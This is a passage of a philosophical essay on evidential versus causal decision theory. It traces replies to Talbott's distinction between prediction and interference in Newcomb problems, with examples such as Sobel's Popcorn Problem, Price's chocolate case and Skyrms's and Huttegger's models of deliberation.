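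On both defences, as on Talbott's view, EDT and CDT give the same advice about ordinary genetic examples, but Talbott's explanation is different. Eells holds that the gene's influence is harmless because it runs through the agent's reasons, whereas Talbott treats it as a form of interference. Eells and Sober hold that decision theory does not cover an influence that controls the act regardless of deliberation, but Talbott models the gene on that kind of influence.

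The disagreement is sharper over the standard problem. Eells's argument also applies to whatever fact about the agent an ordinary predictor relies on, so by his reasoning a self-aware agent who follows EDT takes both boxes. Sobel described a family of arguments that theories like Jeffrey's have this result "when properly applied by an ideal agent". Since Talbott wanted EDT and causal decision theory to diverge on the standard problem, he can't have meant Eells's qualification, or at least not all of it.

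Jeffrey took up Eells's argument in 1981 and presented causal decision theory as a special case of his own. Huw Price cited both men in *Against causal decision theory* (1986) but defended EDT differently. He later illustrated his argument with Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. A pre-migrainous state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, but the chocolate itself does no harm. *Egan and Agents* assigns a migraine a value of −100 and the chocolate +1, and sets the probability of the state at 90% if he eats and 20% if he abstains. EDT then seems to value eating at −89 and abstaining at −20.

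Price objected to the 20% because it comes from a population in which many people abstain because they don't fancy chocolate. If Coco abstains, it will be to avoid bad news about his health, and this motive explains his abstaining without reference to the state. Price appealed to the principle that one should use all the relevant evidence available, including the motive. So Coco needs to know how common the state is among people who abstain *for that reason*. He doesn't know this, so Price concluded that he should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate, which he knows he will enjoy.

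*Egan and Agents* suggests that eating would still be evidence of the state, even if abstaining for this reason gives Coco no evidence about it. I don't think these claims are compatible. If he would abstain only for this reason, eating and abstaining for this reason are the only possibilities, so one can raise the probability of the state only if the other lowers it. The combination wouldn't help Price either, because EDT would still favor abstaining. For example, if the probability of the state is 25% if Coco abstains and 90% if he eats, the expected value of abstaining is −25 and that of eating is −89. Price therefore needs the stronger claim that a free agent can't treat either option as evidence about its causes.

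He defended that claim in 2011 by appeal to the position of someone who is still deliberating. If Coco could find out about the state beforehand, he could then choose whichever option broke the supposed correlation. Price also proposed a test. Assign people at random to smoke or abstain, and the gene will be equally common in both groups, so the woman should ignore the correlation and smoke. Assign people at random to take one box or two, and the result depends on the predictor. If she is a seer who foresees even random choices, the one-boxers will get rich, and Price would take one box. If her powers are a plausible extension of those of real predictors, she will fail, and he would take both. (Nozick's original predictor penalizes people who choose at random, so the test can't be run on that version without changing the rules.)

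Price agrees with Talbott about the gene but divides Talbott's standard problems into two groups. A predictor who reads the agent's reasoning is a genuine predictor, but Price groups her with the gene if she can't foresee random choices. He also doesn't think that EDT and CDT must disagree about the seer. He proposes an account of causation on which the agent's choice counts as affecting what the seer put in the box, so that both theories recommend one-boxing.

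## Replies and later accounts of prediction and interference

### The record of citations

Talbott's paper seems to have had little direct influence. PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for it lists three works, one from 1990 and two from 1991, all by Jordan Howard Sobel. That list is incomplete, but Ahmed's *References* (2018), the bibliography of a Cambridge collection on Newcomb's problem, doesn't include the paper either. Other philosophers have asked how the prediction or the choice comes about, though they may not have taken the question from Talbott.

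### Popcorn

Sobel, who cites Talbott, argued in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991) that EDT and CDT can disagree even for ideal agents who monitor their own beliefs and desires. Some of his cases have no dominant option. One of these, the Popcorn Problem, tests Talbott's claims but wasn't a reply to him, since Sobel had already published it in 1986.

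A man in a cinema wants popcorn and is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that when there is popcorn, and only then, the word "POPCORN" flashes on the screen too fast for anyone to notice. He thinks he is so suggestible that he will go to the lobby if and only if the signal moves him. Sobel ranks the outcomes without giving numbers, but these fit his ranking:

| | There is popcorn | There is none |
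|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −1 | 0 |

Suppose there is popcorn on 5% of evenings, and that on those evenings the signal sends the man to the lobby 96% of the time even if he has decided to stay. If he has decided to stay, he will go only when the signal sends him, so going would prove that there is popcorn. EDT values going at 10 and staying at almost 0. CDT values going at −9 and staying at −0.05.

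The tickle defence faces a difficulty in the cinema case. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays more whatever is in the closed box, so EDT recommends it once the agent's act gives him no further evidence about the box. In the cinema, the best act depends on what the man believes by the time he reaches that stage. An evidential agent calculates that he should go, so he expects to go and becomes nearly sure that there is popcorn in the lobby. His act may then give him no further evidence, but EDT still recommends going because of what he now believes. Sobel thinks he should stay, since he was nearly sure from the start that there was none.

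Eells (1989), in *The Popcorn Problem*, replied that this is not a genuine counterexample to EDT. The man's reasoning is odd, because if he goes as a result of a calculation he would make on any evening, his going is no sign that the signal has flashed. Noticing this would remove his reason to go, but a decision to stay would be unstable, because once he had made it, getting up would again be a sign of popcorn.

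Evaluating his decisions instead of his acts does settle the matter. If the signal works by overturning decisions, a decision to stay is worth about 0.48, because the signal will usually make him go when there is popcorn. A decision to go is worth −9. EDT and CDT agree on both values because the decision neither affects nor indicates whether there is popcorn. Sobel does describe the signal this way at one point, as something that undoes a final decision. On that reading, the signal is a one-sided version of Talbott's interference, and the example supports Talbott.

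The signal could instead work by making the argument for going seem convincing. The man's conclusion would then be evidence of popcorn, and the theories would disagree about this case even though nobody had predicted anything. This version counts against Talbott's claim about common causes, as does a gene that shapes its carriers' reasoning.

Sobel also suggests replacing the signal with a manager who reliably predicts what the man will do and stocks popcorn accordingly. This is a standard problem in Talbott's sense, and the theories diverge on it as Talbott said they would, even for an agent who knows his own mind. But Sobel's case for staying is weaker here. If the man went because of the evidential calculation, the manager would have foreseen this and stocked popcorn, so the man would get some. If he followed CDT and stayed, he would also be right, because the manager would have foreseen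 that and ordered none.

### Hoping instead of choosing

Sobel also argued that ideal evidential and causal agents would "hope for different things" in some cases where they have no choice to make. The two examples here are reconstructions.

A mother watches her son choose between the boxes after an ordinary predictor has filled them. His taking one box would be excellent news for her, since the million would then almost certainly be there. Yet whatever the closed box holds, he would get $1,000 more by taking both. Even if he knows his own inclinations well enough that his choice tells him nothing new, she doesn't know them and would still learn from seeing him choose.

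In a case that involves no action, a gene causes both cancer and a harmless, rather pleasant tingling in the hand. The tingling is terrible news because it is evidence of the gene, but judged by its effects, it is slightly better than no tingling.

The tingling is a common-cause case, and it has no verdict for an evidential theorist to evaluate instead. Still, it counts against Talbott's claim only with a further premise, because he was comparing theories of decision and people don't decide whether to feel a tingling. Sobel's premise is that a good theory of rational choice should fit smoothly into a good theory of rational desires for facts. Armendt gives a reason to resist this premise by separating preferences for action from preferences for news, which he thinks Jeffrey's theory describes correctly. If he is right, a person can reasonably hope not to feel the tingling and still refuse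 to give up a harmless pleasure just because it is a bad sign.

### Slips between verdict and act

The tickle defence is meant to show that a self-aware agent's *choices* give him no evidence about the box. Armendt points out that an evidential theorist needs the same result for his *acts*, and that people sometimes fail to do what they have chosen. The result extends to acts if these slips meet a condition Armendt calls symmetric fallibility. Among people with a full box, choosing two boxes but taking one must be as common as choosing one but taking two, and the same must hold among people with an empty box. The slips then cancel out, so acts are no better evidence than choices.

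The coin and the device violate this condition badly. Among the people with a full box in the earlier example, the device switched 225 from taking two boxes to taking one, and none the other way. Among those with an empty box, it switched 225 from taking one box to taking two, and none the other way.

Armendt's own example is a prisoner's dilemma that Bas van Fraassen suggested. Two prisoners must each confess or keep quiet. In Sobel's figures, both serve four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, but each expects the other to choose as he does. Self-knowledge might deal with that correlation, but van Fraassen added another: whatever might stop one prisoner from confessing after he had decided to would probably stop the other too. Keeping quiet is therefore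 good news for a prisoner even once he knows what he has decided, so EDT tells him to keep quiet.

Sobel accepted that this was possible but found it hard to believe. A stroke or a secret dose of sodium pentothal might overturn a prisoner's decision, but why would it happen to both men if it happened to either? An interferer like Talbott's would provide the connection, for example by tossing one coin and then drugging both prisoners accordingly. (Sobel also argued, in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (1991), that Newcomb's problem can itself be a prisoner's dilemma if the predictor has preferences of her own. Both players then prefer a correctly predicted choice of one box to a correctly predicted choice of two. A predictor with such a stake might well be tempted to interfere.)

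Armendt thinks these cases show that CDT is better than EDT. They are also a reason to want the kind of qualification that Talbott's abstract applies to both theories. With the 90% device, CDT ranks the options correctly either way, but evaluating acts exaggerates the advantage of two-boxing tenfold. The philosopher John Pollock thought that all standard decision theory needed this sort of repair. According to the summaries in Pollock's *Publications* (2013), he gave counterexamples in which an agent may be unable to perform an action, or even to try, and proposed a new definition of expected utility to deal with them.

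### Treating acts as interventions

Clark Glymour and Christopher Meek proposed a different way to get causal advice from the evidential formula. They used causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. In the smoking case, one arrow runs from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer. Someone who treats smoking as a sign of cancer reasons back along the first arrow and forward along the second.

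Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, distinguished conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action to bring it about. They represent the action as an *intervention*, an outside cause that sets whether the person smokes. No arrow runs from the gene to the intervention, so learning that the intervention has occurred provides no evidence about the gene. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, describes the intervention as breaking the arrow between the gene and smoking.

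If the options are interventions, the gene is equally probable whether the person smokes or abstains, and the million is equally probable whether the agent takes one box or two, so EDT gives the same figures as CDT. Glymour and Meek therefore thought that the two camps share a norm and disagree about facts, namely "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making" (quoted in Stern, *Decision and Intervention*).

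Like Talbott's approach, this proposal makes the disagreement depend on how the choice comes about. But intervention in this sense is nearly the opposite of interference, because an agent who intervenes takes control of the act away from everything else, while Talbott's predictor takes it away from the agent. The proposal also does not distinguish the gene from the ordinary predictor, since EDT and CDT agree about both if the agent regards himself as intervening.

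The agent is somewhat justified in regarding himself as intervening when he faces the coin and the device, because nothing about the coin influences his verdict. The verdict isn't strictly an intervention, since it settles the act only when the device is idle. With the ordinary predictor, his verdict depends on the same brain state she scanned. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, notes that an agent who represents himself as intervening represents the predictor as unable to predict his choice. Since the agent knows the predictor's record, he has no reason to think he is an exception.

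Stern writes that an interventionist could reply that only a choice free of such causes is genuine, and that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should ignore the possibility that he isn't intervening. An agent whose conclusions might be planted also had to ignore some cases, but his reasoning had no effect in those cases. With an ordinary predictor, the agent's reasoning does determine what he takes, and the only objection to it is that someone foresaw it.

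The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* makes a related objection. Suppose that an agent's disposition fully determines his choice, and that the predictor errs only because she can't see the disposition clearly. No outside cause is available, yet he still has a decision to make. The post also describes a case in which random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make him take one box. These outside causes are independent of the prediction, so they count as interventions in the technical sense, but they are useless to him because he can't produce them by deliberating. An option must therefore be both independent of the box and something the agent's reasoning can bring about, as it can bring about his verdict when he faces the coin and the device.

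The evidential formula can lead to non-causal advice even for an agent who does intervene. In one of Stern's examples, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a much more dangerous genetic condition. Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition, that all of them are underweight, and that half of the others are underweight if their mothers smoke and none if they don't. Given the prediction, the chance that her baby has the condition is about 18% if she smokes and 100% if she doesn't. Smoking could therefore be the better choice under EDT, even though it can't cure the condition and she would find it unpleasant. Treating her act as an intervention doesn't help, because she already has evidence about one of its effects.

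The formula can also fail when the agent is uncertain about the causal facts. In the blog post's example, which fits the smoking case, an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. Under the first, he has a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of cancer, while under the second, both chances are 10%. Smoking and cancer are independent under each hypothesis. But if he intervenes to smoke, he should become 90% confident of the first hypothesis, so his probability of cancer rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. EDT then recommends abstaining because of a spurious correlation.

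Stern suggests requiring that, immediately before a genuine choice, the agent be equally likely to choose each option. Both hypotheses in the example would then give the intervention a 50% chance, so smoking would favor neither, and the probability of cancer would stay at 50%. Stern leaves open whether genuine choices meet this condition. If they do, a gene that makes someone even slightly more likely to smoke prevents her from choosing genuinely, which fits Talbott's treatment of genes as interference. But a settled character of the sort that an ordinary predictor relies on would also prevent her from choosing genuinely. The condition would therefore put cases with an ordinary predictor in the same category as cases with the gene, and the disagreement that Talbott wanted to keep would disappear.

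The preferred method in the blog post is to evaluate each act under each causal hypothesis and then average the results. This is essentially Lewis's version of CDT, and it no longer requires interventions.

### Whether a predicted choice is a real one

Jeffrey came to think that Newcomb problems are not decisions at all, because people who know so much about how their acts correlate with the boxes' contents can't see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replied that an agent can create evidence about her own acts that outweighs any earlier correlation. He had argued in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. Suppose 99% of people with a certain brain scan take one box. A woman with that scan who firmly decides to take both has much better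 evidence about what she will do than the scan provides. She can therefore regard the choice as hers even though someone has predicted it. Joyce concluded that Newcomb problems are real decisions and count against EDT.

This supports Talbott's view that the theories conflict over genuine prediction. It also gives a reason to treat interference differently, because Joyce's argument relies on a close connection between an agent's beliefs about her acts and the immediate causes of those acts. The 90% device breaks that connection, since someone who has resolved to take both boxes will do so only 55% of the time, however certain she is.

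Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, thought the usual arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing were both incomplete. He argued that a more complete argument must consider how the predictor makes his prediction, and that it supports a form of CDT. Talbott also considers the predictor's method, but he uses it to decide when EDT and CDT disagree, not which of them is right. Talbott's classification could therefore be correct even if Pollock's argument fails.

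### Deliberation that breaks the correlation

Eells and Jeffrey expected a self-aware evidential agent to end up taking both boxes. Brian Skyrms modelled the agent's deliberation and found that it might never reach that decision. Huttegger explains what prevents this and proposes a solution.

The *gap* is the probability of the million given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. EDT favors one-boxing whenever the gap is above 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 that a one-boxer gives up. In Skyrms's model, the agent becomes more confident that he will choose whichever option currently looks better. The gap shrinks to zero as he becomes certain of either choice, because by then he knows his own inclinations.

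Suppose he starts undecided, with a gap of 0.9. One-boxing looks far better, so he becomes more confident that he will take one box, which shrinks the gap. When it reaches 0.001, the options tie. If he became any more confident, two-boxing would look better and his confidence would fall again, so he is stuck. For example, if t is his probability of taking both boxes and the gap is 3.6 × t × (1 − t), he stops when t is about 0.03%. Skyrms described such an agent as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

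Huttegger asks why the agent should stop thinking at that point. The agent's act would still be evidence about the box, so he could still learn something by examining how he decides. In Huttegger's model, the gap therefore keeps closing when the options tie. Once it falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better and t starts to rise. Since the gap never opens again, t goes to 1. An agent who follows EDT may lean towards one box for a while, but he ends up certain that he will take both.

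If deliberation works like this, Talbott's claim that the theories diverge on genuine prediction holds only for agents who can't fully see how they decide. Lewis granted that the tickle defence rules out Newcomb problems for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he wanted decision theory to cover partly rational agents too. Huttegger answers that CDT also demands more than some agents can manage, and that we should compare the best versions of both theories.

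Some standard problems remain even so. Huttegger allows that an agent may believe the predictor knows more than he does about how he decides. Stern mentions a predictor who bases her forecast on both the agent's inclination and whether he follows through with it. Knowing his inclination doesn't tell the agent everything she foresaw, so his act can still be evidence about the box. Because she doesn't interfere, this is a standard problem by Talbott's definition.

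Huttegger would count it as a failure of integrity, because something besides the agent's own reasons must be influencing what he does. But that influence might be a habit of second thoughts, which the predictor might know about, rather than something anyone imposed on him.
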